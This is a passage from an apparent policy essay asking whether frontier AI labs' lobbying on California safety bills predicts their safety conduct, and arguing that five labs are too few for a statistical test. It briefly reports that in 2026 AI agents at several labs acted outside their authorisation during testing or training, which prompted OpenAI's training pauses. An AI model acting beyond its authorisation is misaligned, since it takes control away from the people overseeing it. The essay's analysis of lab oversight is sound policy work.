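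xAI is the clearest exception. Its owner endorsed SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills, yet the experts gave it a failing grade and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk's post was a weak signal to begin with. Reviewers also noticed a gap between what Musk says and what the company does. Support from a chief executive may therefore say little about a lab unless the company itself takes a position.

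The index also shows how companies can sign a commitment instead of acting on it, much as in Responsible Care. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, signed the 2024 Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework. Neither had published one by June 2026, yet the experts still gave some credit for signing. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

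### Anthropic's dropped pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. One of the experts on the index wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel nonetheless gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the best grade of the nine companies, because it was still the most detailed. Both judgements can be right, since a detailed policy is useful even without a pledge to stop, but stopping would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous.

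Anthropic's support for SB 53 did not commit it to keeping the pledge, because the law lets developers loosen their frameworks and never requires a pause. Its decisions to support the law and not to keep the pledge may have the same cause, since Anthropic cited competitive pressure in explaining both. A company that expects to give way under pressure has a good reason to want a law that binds its competitors too. On this reading, Anthropic's support for regulation was sincere but was not evidence that it would resist that pressure on its own. The critics' reading, that Anthropic supports rules only when they burden it little, is also consistent with these facts.

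OpenAI's case points the other way. In 2026 AI agents at several labs acted outside their authorisation during testing or training, and OpenAI responded by stopping some of its work. It announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

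These decisions were costly, and no law required them. The shelved release is more impressive because the company acted on its own test results before the public had the model. The pauses came after failures, when state attorneys general were asking questions, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do unprompted. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The index had earlier criticised the company for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisory group, and a voluntary pause does not change that arrangement.

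This case is also weaker evidence against the assumption than it first appears, because OpenAI had begun endorsing state safety laws by June 2026, two months before it announced the first pause. The assumption leads to the wrong prediction if the relevant evidence is OpenAI's earlier lobbying, but to the right one if it is the company's latest position. Kwon and colleagues measured emissions over the three years after the lobbying, and nobody has established the right interval for an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

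### Why five companies are too few

Such choices about dates and categories can decide the result when there are only five companies. Suppose a reader ranks the labs by their support for binding rules as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That order matches the index scores exactly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But another reader, using the same facts, might put xAI second because Musk supported SB 1047. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, then falls from 1 to 0.4. About a quarter of random orderings would score at least that high.

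The index describes OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53 in its evidence sheet, but as "opposing SB 53" in its account of the experts' views. OpenAI's letter to Newsom supports either description, depending on whether asking for an exemption counts as opposition.

Only about five frontier labs take part in American politics on a significant scale, which is too few to test reliably whether lobbying predicts safety conduct. If the true correlation were 0.5, which is strong by the standards of research on companies, a study would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85.

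A better test would need an outcome that every lab had to report in the same way, as factories do for the Toxic Release Inventory. For AI, this could be the number of promised safety tests that a lab skipped or finished late, or the number of times a model got past its controls. California will collect some of this information under SB 53 but will publish only anonymous totals, which researchers cannot match to a company's lobbying. A version of the FRONTIER Act that published each company's yearly audits would give researchers much more information.

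Researchers would also have to decide how to classify each lab's position on a bill before looking at the lab's safety record. They would need rules for requests for exemptions, opposition by a trade association, and a chief executive's personal views. A law that required lobbyists to state which side they were on would remove much of the guesswork.

With these in place, researchers could study decisions as well as companies. Each lab releases several models a year and takes positions on many bills, so five labs could supply hundreds of observations. Observations from the same lab would not be independent, since one management team makes all its decisions, but researchers could compare a lab with itself before and after it changed its position. They could also use the same check as Kwon and colleagues. If lobbying on frontier safety is evidence of how a lab treats risk, then the lab's lobbying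 on copyright or data-centre permits should predict its safety record less well.

OpenAI is the best current candidate for a before-and-after comparison because it changed its position in June 2026. But its safety failures that summer changed so much else at the company that it would be very hard to separate their effects from those of the new position.
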